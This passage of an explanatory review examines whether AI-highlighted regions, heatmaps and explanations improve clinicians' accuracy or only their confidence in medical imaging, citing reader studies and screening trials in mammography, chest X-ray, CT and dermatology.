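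Every reader worked alone first and with the AI second, so the readers may have become more reluctant to recall women for reasons unrelated to the AI. That would both lower sensitivity and raise specificity. It probably doesn't explain the whole change, because recalls fell by 32 percentage points for the missed cancers and by only 18 for the falsely marked healthy women.

The changes in gaze were much smaller. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a difference of about one fixation in a 30-second reading. On the falsely marked cases, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with the AI and 0.56 without it. Both differences were statistically significant, but that only means they are unlikely to be due to chance.

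Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area, and therefore missed the lesions. Less searching may be part of the explanation, but a 6% drop in the rate of fixations seems too small to explain why the number of cancers found fell by nearly half. The rate is an average over the whole mammogram, so it does not show whether readers looked at the cancer. It also seems to leave out much of what their eyes did, since half-second fixations at that rate would fill only about a quarter of the reading time.

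Readers may have seen the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. The results fit this explanation at least as well as the idea that they stopped searching too early. A prompt to look at neglected parts of the breast would help only readers who had stopped too early.

Median reading time rose with the number of marks, from 25 seconds for cases with none to 34 seconds for cases with four or more. These were different cases, so some of the increase may come from complicated mammograms that get more marks and would take longer to read anyway.

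The readers had little experience with AI, and more practice could change the results in either direction. They might learn what the software tends to miss, or they might come to rely on it more. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna who wrote an accompanying editorial, warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to an accurate system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases.

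### A study in which less searching went with better reading

Gommers and colleagues found a larger change in gaze, but their radiologists did better with AI. The 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without AI software called Transpara. Their average AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. In the 900 readings of women with cancer, they found the cancer 735 times without the AI and 785 times with it, a sensitivity of 81.7% compared with 87.2% (p = 0.06). Specificity and reading time barely changed.

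With the AI, the radiologists looked at less of the breast (9.5%, down from 11.1%) and spent longer looking at the lesion (5.4 seconds, up from 4.4).

The radiologists did not reach the lesion any sooner, however. The researchers attribute this to the marks appearing only when a radiologist clicked a button (Hall, 2025, *Mammography Study*). The radiologists seem to have begun with their usual search, taking into account the AI's overall risk category for the examination. After clicking, they turned mainly to the marked regions.

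The team also sorted the remaining misses into search, recognition and decision errors. *Sharper Screening* (2025), a trade press summary, describes the error rates as unchanged, so the marks did not clearly reduce one kind of error more than the others.

In *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from RSNA, which publishes *Radiology*, Gommers suggests that low AI scores reassured radiologists and high scores prompted them to take a more careful second look. Taib and colleagues observed what may be the same reassurance when the AI had not flagged a cancer. Gommers acknowledges that relying too heavily on wrong suggestions could lead to missed cancers, but considers the risk fairly low because the AI is so accurate.

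According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Jeremy Wolfe, who wrote the editorial on this study, pointed out that the AI alone had done better than the radiologists with its help, so they could have trusted it more. Some of the remaining errors on these mammograms came from relying on the AI too little.

The two mammography studies are easy to reconcile. Taib and colleagues reported separate results for cases the AI got wrong, whereas Gommers and colleagues averaged over all cases, most of which the AI got right. An average gain of 5.5 points in sensitivity could easily include a loss on the few cancers the AI missed.

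Two-thirds of the women in one study and half in the other had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, so the readers had good reason to keep looking. Wolfe notes that readers miss a larger share of cancers when the disease is rarer. A reader who sees about one cancer in a hundred women has less reason to doubt an unmarked mammogram, so a missing AI mark could do more harm in practice than in these tests.

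### Chest X-rays and differences between readers

Marks do not always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists looked for lung nodules and masses on 180 chest X-rays with boxes visible from the start. At least two weeks later, they read the same X-rays without boxes. The researchers controlled the boxes so that 96 of the 120 abnormal X-rays had a correct box and the other 24 had none on the lesion. They told the radiologists the boxes came from an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

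On X-rays with correct boxes, the radiologists first looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and spent 1.3 seconds longer on it. Their coverage of the lungs also rose by 10.5 percentage points, and they took 4.9 seconds longer overall. Perhaps they searched more widely because they knew that the boxes missed one lesion in five. They may also have been less thorough on the second reading, which was always the one without boxes.

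The gaze results leave out X-rays on which the box was missing or wrong, but the paper's accuracy figures cover them. Those figures convert to the following numbers of lesions found.

| | Boxed lesions found, of 96 (without boxes → with boxes) | Unboxed lesions found, of 24 (without boxes → with boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 67 → 80 | 14 → 17 |
| Radiologist 2 | 79 → 95 | 16 → 2 |
| Radiologist 3 | 61 → 82 | 11 → 13 |

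With the boxes, two of the radiologists found more of the boxed lesions and no fewer of the unboxed ones. The third, Radiologist 2, found nearly every boxed lesion but almost none of the unboxed ones. Radiologist 2 was also the fastest, taking a median of 5.2 seconds on correctly boxed X-rays, compared with 14.6 and 13.2 seconds for the other two. On the 12 healthy X-rays with a false box, Radiologist 2 was right seven times without the boxes and only twice with them.

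The boxes completely changed which patients' lesions Radiologist 2 missed, but this reader's overall sensitivity rose only from 95 of 120 lesions to 97. Someone looking only at the total would miss this effect. Because the study had three readers, it cannot show how common this pattern is.

### When the gains outweigh the losses

Whether marks help overall depends on how often the software is right. Let c be the share of lesions that it marks correctly, g the increase in the radiologist's detection rate for those lesions, and h the decrease in her detection rate for all the others. The change in her overall detection rate is then

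change = c × g − (1 − c) × h

The marks help only if c × g is greater than (1 − c) × h, which is the same as

c > h / (g + h)

Suppose marks raise detection by 15 percentage points on the lesions they cover (g = 0.15) and lower it by 30 points on the rest (h = 0.30). Marks then improve overall detection only if c, the share of lesions marked, exceeds 0.30/0.45, or two-thirds. If the software marks 80 of 100 lesions, the radiologist finds 12 more of the marked lesions and misses 6 more of the unmarked ones, for a net gain of 6. If it marks only 60, she finds 9 more and misses 12 more, for a net loss of 3 compared with reading without the software.

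Radiologist 2 in the chest X-ray study was close to this limit. For that reader, g was 16/96 (0.17) and h was 14/24 (0.58), so the boxes needed to cover at least 78% of the lesions to do no harm, and they covered 80%.

The effect of a given loss on missed lesions depends on how many lesions the AI misses. In Taib and colleagues' set, the AI had found 65% of the cancers. With a loss of 32 points on the rest, the marks would have to raise detection of the marked cancers by more than 17 points to offset it. If the AI found 90% of the cancers and readers lost the same 32 points on the rest, a gain of 4 points would be enough. A screening programme therefore cannot use results from a set full of AI errors to judge whether its software does more harm than good, although those results do show which patients are harmed.

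The size of g is limited because marks can only improve detection of lesions that the radiologist would otherwise have missed, and software tends to mark the ones she would have found anyway. In the 2004 experiment, readers without the software caught 90% of the cancers that it had marked correctly, so perfect use of those marks could have added only 10 points. They also caught 46% of the cancers it had not marked, so detection of those could have fallen by up to 46 points.

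A vendor could increase c by lowering the threshold for showing a mark, but this would also add false marks. Radiologists might start to ignore the marks, which would reduce g, and each extra mark takes time to check. Taib and colleagues want vendors to reduce missed cancers without showing more marks, which requires a better model.

The condition counts only the lesions found and gives each one equal weight. A hospital would also have to consider how many healthy patients would have further tests because of false alarms caused by the marks, and whether the lesions that the software misses are especially dangerous.

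Attribution maps are unlikely to meet the condition. The best hit rate in Chapagai and colleagues' tests was 57.5% of lesions. If marks covered that share, the radiologist would detect about four fewer lesions per 100, given the illustrative gains and losses above. The true value of c would be below 57.5%, because the model also misses some findings. But a radiologist who knows how vague heatmaps are might pay less attention to them, which would reduce both g and h.

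## Whether highlighted regions improve detection or only confidence

A radiologist who sees a highlighted region almost always sees the AI's answer as well, and an answer from an accurate model can improve her reading even if nothing on the scan is highlighted. To learn what the highlighting contributes, researchers have to give readers the same answers with and without it. Few studies do this, and most compare a complete AI product with no AI.

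### Separating the region from the advice

A recent test of qER, a commercial product for CT scans of the head, shows the difficulty. qER lists the abnormalities it finds and marks them with an overlay. In Novak (2026), 30 readers from four British hospital trusts interpreted 150 scans, first unaided and then, after a two-week gap, with the software. The readers were 10 radiologists, 15 emergency clinicians and 5 radiographers, who take the scans. With the software, the readers' sensitivity for critical abnormalities rose from 82.8% to 89.7%, but their specificity fell from 84.5% to 78.9%.

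The list of findings could account for all of this. A doctor who reads that a scan contains a bleed will look for one whether or not an overlay marks it, and she may convince herself that she sees one that isn't there. The study therefore cannot show how much the overlay helped or harmed.

Measuring the overlay's effect takes three conditions. If a is accuracy without AI, b is accuracy with the AI's answer, and c is accuracy with the answer and the region, then

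effect of the advice = b − a

effect of the region = c − b

A study that compares only unaided readers with readers given both the AI's answer and a heatmap measures their combined effect. Suppose readers are right on 70% of scans alone, 80% with the AI's answer, and 78% with the answer and a heatmap. Without the middle condition, the study would show that AI with a heatmap raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, but not that adding the heatmap to the answer lowered it by 2.

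### Grading brain tumours

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024), Jin, Fatehi and colleagues tested all three conditions. They recruited 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them residents, to distinguish glioblastoma, the most aggressive kind of glioma, from lower-grade gliomas on 25 brain MRI scans. For each scan, the surgeons answered first alone, again after seeing the AI's prediction, and a third time after also seeing a SmoothGrad heatmap. The researchers had compared 16 heatmap methods and chosen SmoothGrad as the most faithful to their model.

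Surgeons averaged 82.5% accuracy alone and 87.7% with the prediction, a gain of 5.2 points. Adding the heatmap raised accuracy to 88.5%. That further gain of 0.8 points amounts to one more correct answer for every five surgeons and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

The AI was right on 22 of the 25 scans, or 88%, so the surgeons ended up about as accurate as the AI. They changed their answers only when they disagreed with it, and their decisions moved closer to the AI's. To do much better than the AI, they would have had to recognise its three mistakes. According to Jin and colleagues, the heatmaps gave no reasons, context or descriptions of clinical features that would have helped the surgeons recognise them.

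The surgeons also rated how well each heatmap agreed with their own judgment, from 0 to 10. Among the published examples, one heatmap for a correct prediction averaged 3.1, while one for a wrong prediction averaged 6.7. However, the researchers had doubts about the second scan's true label, so the AI may have been right there too.

The design may understate the effect of heatmaps. Each surgeon had committed to an answer moments before the heatmap appeared, and people are often reluctant to change their minds twice about the same scan.

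### Diagnosing melanoma

Two larger studies come from dermatology, where doctors use a magnifying instrument called a dermatoscope to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from ordinary moles (nevi). The AI in both studies outlined suspicious features with polygons and named them, for example "black dots or globules in the periphery of the lesion". Any benefit could therefore come from the words, the outlines or both.

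Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested 116 clinicians in three phases. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 66.2% when they worked alone, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis and 73.2% with explanations added. As with the neurosurgeons, the diagnosis clearly improved accuracy, while the explanations added less than a percentage point (p = 0.34). With explanations, 52 clinicians did better, 34 did worse and 30 did the same.

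Clinicians with more experience in dermatoscopy tended to gain slightly more from the explanations. Those who rarely used a dermatoscope did worse with explanations than with the diagnosis alone. Perhaps clinicians need to know what a feature means before its outline helps them.

The follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller et al., 2024), was more favourable. It tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as each diagnosed 16 lesions. Their accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations added (p = 0.013), or about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. The software displayed only its highest-confidence explanation, whereas the earlier version displayed all of them, which the researchers suspect was too much for clinicians to take in.

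However, the dermatologists always saw the explanations second. They reviewed the same 16 lesions in the same order an average of three weeks after seeing the plain diagnoses, and nobody saw the plain diagnoses twice for comparison. Some of the gain could therefore come from practice or from a second look at the lesions. The researchers argue that doctors are unlikely to recall particular lesions because they remember medical images poorly, but the dermatologists could still have become more used to the task and to the AI.

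The eye-tracking data cannot show whether highlighted regions improve detection or only confidence. The dermatologists made more fixations with explanations, but the screen also had more on it. The average rose from 14.2 fixations to 16.7 when they agreed with the AI, and from 19.6 to 22.7 when they disagreed. They made more fixations when they disagreed, with or without explanations, so they were already checking the AI's diagnosis before explanations were added.

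The table compares the three studies. Its ranges are approximations calculated from the published p-values, assuming each p-value came from a paired t-test.

| Readers and task | Alone | With the AI's answer | With answer and explanation | Gain from the explanation, in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons, brain tumours | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% | 0.8 (−0.9 to 2.5) |
| 116 clinicians, melanoma | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | 0.9 (−1.0 to 2.8) |
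| 76 dermatologists, melanoma | not measured | 79.9% | 82.7% | 2.8 (0.6 to 5.0) |

The three studies' results are more consistent than their p-values make them appear. A true gain of 1 or 2 points from highlighting could explain all three, as could a smaller gain in the first two and a practice effect in the third. In the two studies that measured it, seeing the AI's answer improved performance by 5 or 6 points.

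All of these readers only had to classify a tumour or mole that was already clearly visible. A highlighted region can help more when the reader might overlook the abnormality.

### Finding lung nodules

Jennifer Tang and colleagues tested different ways of displaying AI findings in a 2023 study, *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces on Lung Nodule and Mass Detection on Chest Radiographs*. Ten radiologists read 140 chest X-rays, 81 of which showed a nodule or mass. They read with no AI, with a text statement of the AI's finding, with the text and a confidence score, or with the text, the score and an overlay on the image.

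The AUC was 0.82 without AI, 0.87 with the text alone, 0.77 with the text and score, and 0.80 with the text, score and overlay. Only the text-only display differed significantly from reading without AI. Yet eight of the ten radiologists preferred the display with the overlay.

AUC fell when the score was added without an overlay, so the fall is not evidence that the overlay did harm. Adding the overlay to the score raised AUC from 0.77 to 0.80, so the overlay may have helped slightly. The study also shows that radiologists' preferences are a poor guide to which display helps them most.

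In the pneumothorax test by Wollek and colleagues, too, adding a map to the model's prediction barely changed how many cases the readers found.

### Chest X-rays with correct advice

Another 2023 experiment, by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, varied whether its advice came with an annotation on the X-ray. The researchers sent eight chest X-rays to 223 physicians, of whom 106 were radiologists and 117 were specialists in internal or emergency medicine. They labelled the advice as coming either from an AI or from a human radiologist.

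Morton reports in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* that physicians were more accurate when the advice had an annotation. However, the figures in the report measure the effect of labeling the advice as AI rather than human, not the effect of the annotation. With the AI label, non-radiologists did 5.66% better and radiologists 3.41% better, but only the non-radiologists' gain was statistically significant. Radiologists' confidence rose by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale in the same comparison.

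All the advice in the experiment was correct, so anything that made physicians more willing to follow it would have raised their accuracy, even a mark that only looked authoritative. The same mark might have lowered their accuracy if the advice had been wrong.

### The brain-scan study of 2026

The best evidence in favour of highlighted regions comes from a later experiment by Gaube's group, which did include wrong advice. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023, 125 participants from ten countries read 50 head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. Each read every scan in three separate sessions: with no AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction and annotations. The researchers randomised the order, which removes the main weakness of the melanoma follow-up.

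They report that annotated advice made readers less likely to reject correct predictions and improved both performance and confidence, particularly on the more difficult scans with a bleed. One would expect a highlighted region to help on these scans. A reader who can't see the bleed has to decide whether to believe the AI, but a mark that takes her to the right slice may let her see the blood for herself.

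*The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results for the 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced readers. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. For a reader who was right on 80% of scans when working alone, that would raise the odds from 4 to 1 to about 7.4 to 1, or about 88% correct.

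The trial supports the claim that annotations help, but the 1.84 doesn't measure how much. It compares annotated advice with reading unaided, so it combines the effects of the advice and the annotations. It also counts only scans on which the AI was right. Yesil's figures comparing annotated with plain advice are ratings of how useful readers found it, and annotated advice scored 0.12 points higher.

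Reading time hardly changed. With correct annotated advice, readers were 1.8 seconds faster than without AI, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.071). Checking the marked regions probably took up much of the time readers saved on searching.

Overall, readers in the trial lost more accuracy by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, partly because the AI was right on 40 of the 50 scans. At that rate, a reader who rejected 10% of the correct advice and accepted 30% of the wrong advice would make four errors from the first and three from the second. *Calibrating Reliance*, which tested more than 300 medical professionals on six kinds of diagnosis, also found that they ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. AI advice raised their average accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Marks that help readers accept correct advice could therefore be useful,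 provided the AI is usually right.

### Why confidence is a poor substitute

Explanations raise clinicians' confidence more consistently than their accuracy. Chanda and colleagues reported in their first melanoma study that explanations increased clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the AI's diagnoses by 18%. Both increases were statistically significant.

Those percentages make the change look larger than it was. The average ratings in the paper work out to a rise in confidence from 7.5 with the AI's diagnosis to 7.8 with explanations, and a rise in trust from 6.7 to 7.0, both about 3.5%. The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage change on each image. If one rating doubles from 4 to 8 and another halves from 8 to 4, the average rating stays the same, but the average percentage change is +25%.

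Clinicians' trust depended much more on whether they agreed with the AI than on whether it gave an explanation. Trust averaged 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they didn't, a gap more than ten times as large as the gain from explanations. They also trusted the AI's uncertain predictions about as much as its confident ones (6.96 and 6.95), although the software marked which were which.

The clinicians agreed with the AI on 79.5% of images with explanations and 77.1% without them. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9% with explanations. This second increase could be due to chance (p = 0.126), but there is no sign that explanations made clinicians more selective about which diagnoses to accept.

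Other kinds of explanation have had similar effects. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested a model that estimates gestational age by comparing the image with typical examples. The explanations raised clinicians' confidence but not their trust in the model or reliance on it, and some clinicians did worse with them.

Commercial chest X-ray software can raise confidence in the same way. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* summarises a 2026 study by Lemke and colleagues in which five radiologists read 1,861 X-rays from 1,200 patients, once without AI and once with each of four products. Four of the five became more confident, and three became faster by 6 to 17 seconds per case, but none of the products consistently made them more accurate. Extra false alarms made some combinations of radiologist and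 product less accurate for lung nodules and fluid around the lungs. The study compared whole products with no AI, so it can't isolate the effect of the marks, but these radiologists would have been wrong to take their confidence as evidence that the software was helping.

More confidence is useful when the answer is right. DHInsights describes an experiment in which written explanations from a language model did not make physicians significantly more accurate than the AI's prediction alone did, but their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. A confident radiologist might order fewer unnecessary follow-up scans, and a doubtful one might consult a colleague. An average rise in confidence does not show whether confidence tracks accuracy, so researchers need to record confidence separately for right and wrong answers.

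HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports on a skin disease study in *Nature Medicine* by researchers at MIT, Stanford and Columbia, which compared a bare prediction with heatmaps, similar images and language-model explanations. Clinicians did best with the prediction alone. All the explanations made members of the public more accurate, largely because people deferred to the AI.

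### Small studies with large gains

Some studies report much better results. Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, had three radiologists classify 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, so errors fell from about 30 to about one.

The study's design gives several reasons to doubt that heatmaps could do this in general. The radiologists always read the images without heatmaps first, so practice and the second look could explain part of the gain. The model was about 99% accurate in testing, so a display that revealed its answer would have brought the radiologists close to that figure even if it explained nothing. The radiologists also made so few errors at the start that these images were evidently much easier than the ones on which radiologists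 miss cancers.

The number of readers also matters. A study in which three radiologists read 912 images can estimate precisely how those three perform on those images and still reveal very little about radiologists in general, because readers can differ widely. In the chest X-ray study with boxes, Radiologist 2 lost almost all the unboxed lesions, while two colleagues lost none.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recruited 40 radiographers and 54 radiography students online. Each participant judged whether X-rays of the arm or hand showed an abnormality, then saw a heatmap and could change the answer, and only later saw the AI's diagnosis. This unusual order helps to separate the effect of the heatmap from the effect of the AI's advice, though not completely, since a bright patch over a bone suggests a fracture.

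The researchers deliberately used a model that did well in the laboratory but badly on hospital X-rays. It was right on 12 of the 21 examinations. Feedback from the AI improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong and, among students, when the X-ray showed an abnormality. The second exception is worrying because the purpose of the examination is to find abnormalities. Participants' trust in the AI fell during the study. Each person judged only three examinations, so they seem to have noticed quickly that the model was unreliable, although either the heatmaps or the obviously wrong diagnoses could have alerted them.

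### The pattern across 51 studies

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging AI. Thirty-seven used attribution methods, and Grad-CAM was the most common single method. The table shows how many studies explicitly measured each outcome.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive result |
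|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong advice | 6 | 2 (33%) |

The 68% figure for diagnostic decisions doesn't isolate the effect of explanations on accuracy, because the review included studies that compared explained AI with no AI as well as studies that compared it with unexplained AI. The review counts the neurosurgeon study as a success because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, although it also notes that adding the heatmap to the prediction made no significant difference. The total doesn't show how many of the other 22 positive results came from the AI's advice rather than the explanation.

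The figure for trust has a different problem, which is that 20 of the 51 studies had no comparison group and only asked clinicians to rate what they saw. A favourable rating in such a study shows that clinicians liked the explanation, but not that it increased their trust. About two-thirds of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias.

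The results are much less encouraging for safety, which only six studies explicitly tested. Two were positive, two were negative, one was mixed and one found no effect. Both positive studies included a safeguard against overreliance that ordinary heatmaps lack, such as arguments for opposing diagnoses.

### A trial in an emergency department

Among the studies with a low risk of bias, Ud Din and colleagues found only one that tested AI with explanations in real time on current patients. In that study, researchers added an AI with Grad-CAM heatmaps to the workflow of an emergency department with 45 physicians. The AI was highly accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

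The physicians may have ignored the AI, or they may have usually agreed with it and had little to change. A hospital can find out which by counting the cases where physician and AI disagreed and checking which was right. Either way, the result contrasts with laboratory studies, where researchers prompt readers to reconsider by asking for a second answer, which busy emergency physicians are not asked to give.

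The null result applies to the advice and the heatmap together. If the physicians never acted on the AI's advice, the heatmap could not have improved their decisions.

### What radiologists say heatmaps do for them

Radiologists who use AI every day often praise heatmaps. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The radiologists had each used AI for chest X-rays for about four years. One called the heatmap and the confidence level the most useful parts of the display. Another said, "If it flags something I didn't see, I'll recheck that spot."

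That remark describes a radiologist using the region as a pointer to check their own reading. An AI expert in the same study instead described the heatmap as showing what the AI is looking at.

The radiologists seem to rely more on experience to judge the AI. One said she and her colleagues know which findings it handles well and which it handles badly. Another said they had learned what it often gets wrong and recheck those findings. This knowledge comes from seeing many cases and their outcomes, so a radiologist could acquire it without heatmaps.

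*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, which tested simulated tools for assessing how far a cancer has spread, found that radiologists were more willing to adopt AI with explanations than without. They praised the simplest explanation because it fit easily into their work, although it was less informative than the others. Many felt the deeper explanations were not worth the effort.

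These accounts are good evidence of how radiologists use heatmaps, but not of whether patients benefit. A radiologist remembers the nodule that a heatmap helped her find, but she usually never learns about one that both she and the software missed. The radiologists in Tang and colleagues' study likewise preferred a display that did not improve their results.

### Detection marks in American breast screening

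The largest body of patient-level evidence concerns the older detection software for mammograms. This software marked areas of the image but gave no written diagnosis, so the marks were its only advice. American clinics adopted it widely after early studies suggested it would find more cancers.

*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Joshua Fenton and colleagues, 2007) covered about 222,000 women at 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities introduced computer-aided detection software during the study. Afterwards, their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and their biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that increase could be due to chance.

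Critics objected that these radiologists were still learning to use the software and that film mammography was being phased out. Constance Lehman and colleagues answered both objections in 2015 with *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. They compared more than 600,000 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, specificity was almost identical, and the radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way.

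Clinics that buy the software may have different staff and patients from clinics that don't. Lehman and colleagues therefore also looked at 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with the software and some without. With the software, these radiologists' odds of detecting a cancer that was present were about half as high. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range for the odds ratio of 0.29 to 0.97, but it is hard to reconcile with a benefit large enough to justify the software.

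Many people blame the software's poor accuracy for this disappointment. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an argument by Pesapane and colleagues that radiologists may also have contributed, by relying too much on the marks or second-guessing a correct first reading. Both explanations could be right, because poor software produces many false marks and misses many cancers, and both errors do more damage if radiologists give the marks too much weight.

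### Recent screening trials

Modern AI has done much better in screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, Kristina Lång, Veronica Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard European practice of two radiologists reading every mammogram. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, compared with 5.0 in the other group. They did 44% fewer readings with AI support, and false alarms hardly increased.

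Results from 2026 strengthen the case for a real benefit. Cancers found between screening rounds, many of which screening had missed, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported reading was no worse.

Highlighted regions were one part of a larger change. The AI gave each mammogram a cancer risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The radiologists could see the score, and they also saw marks on higher-risk mammograms. A radiologist who knows a mammogram is in the highest risk group has reason to search it more carefully even without a mark.

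Germany's PRAIM study comes closer to testing a second look. Nora Eisemann and colleagues (2025) followed about 463,000 women at 12 screening sites. Radiologists who used the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who did not. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, the software raised an alert and marked the suspicious area. This happened about 4,000 times, and around 200 of the women had breast cancer.

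That is roughly one cancer for every 20 alerts, far better than the one confirmed miss for every 151 flags in Topff and colleagues' chest X-ray study, although screening software looks for only one disease. Some of these cancers would have been found anyway, because a second radiologist also read the mammograms. The alert and the mark appeared together, and an alert alone might have led radiologists to many of the same cancers. The radiologists also chose when to use the AI, so its use was not randomized.

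A trial could isolate the effect of the marks by giving every radiologist the same scores and alerts and randomly hiding the marks on half of the mammograms. The trial would have to be very large. If six in 1,000 women have cancer and the marks raise sensitivity by one percentage point, radiologists would find six more cancers per 100,000 women. In a trial the size of MASAI, with about 53,000 women in each group, the expected difference would be about three cancers.

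## Whether explanations help readers reject wrong AI advice

An explanation can serve as a check on the AI only if it leads readers to reject more of the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones. To test this, researchers have to include known errors in the advice they give readers. Several groups have done so since 2023, mostly with simulated AI.

### How far wrong advice misleads radiologists

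Radiologists often follow wrong advice that comes with no explanation. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram but highlighted nothing on the image. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

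| Radiologists | Rated correctly after a correct suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still gave the wrong category more than half the time.

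The gap between the two columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it also includes the help from correct ones. Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, but unaided radiologists would probably have scored somewhere between the two figures. The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses that need further testing.

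RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* reports that Dratsch has suggested remedies including showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. General teaching may not be enough, since Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy. An explanation attached to each answer is a more specific remedy, because it gives the reader something to check on the scan.

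### Boxes compared with example images

In 2022, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and other institutions tested two kinds of explanation on 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Most of the physicians were still in training. Each looked at eight chest X-rays and then saw advice from a simulated AI, which was correct on six and wrong on two. Some physicians saw a box on the X-ray around the region that supposedly led to the advice, and the others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's own.

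| Advice | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with example images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Wrong | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |

When the advice was correct, physicians clearly did better with boxes than with example images. The largest differences were for a rib fracture, which 64% of physicians diagnosed with a box and 46% with an example image, and for a hiatus hernia (97% with a box and 80% with an example image).

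When the advice was wrong, the difference between the two kinds of explanation could easily be due to chance. A simple calculation that treats every answer as independent gives a range from 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better. Physicians did better with boxes on four of the eight X-rays and worse on the other four. They got about three-quarters of the diagnoses wrong with either kind of explanation.

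The experiment did not include advice without an explanation, so it cannot show whether boxes are better than no explanation. If the example images made physicians doubt correct advice, boxes would look good by comparison even if they had no effect. Three expert radiologists drew the boxes by hand, and drew them more tightly when the AI's stated confidence was high. The results therefore apply to carefully placed marks, which are much more precise than most attribution maps.

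The researchers also measured simple trust, their term for reliance without verification. They divided the degree to which a physician's diagnosis agreed with the advice by the time she spent considering it. Quick agreement gives a large positive score, quick disagreement gives a large negative one, and a slow decision either way gives a score near zero. Boxes raised this score for both correct and wrong advice. In RSNA's press release on the study, a team member calls this trust a possible double-edged sword because it risks over-reliance.

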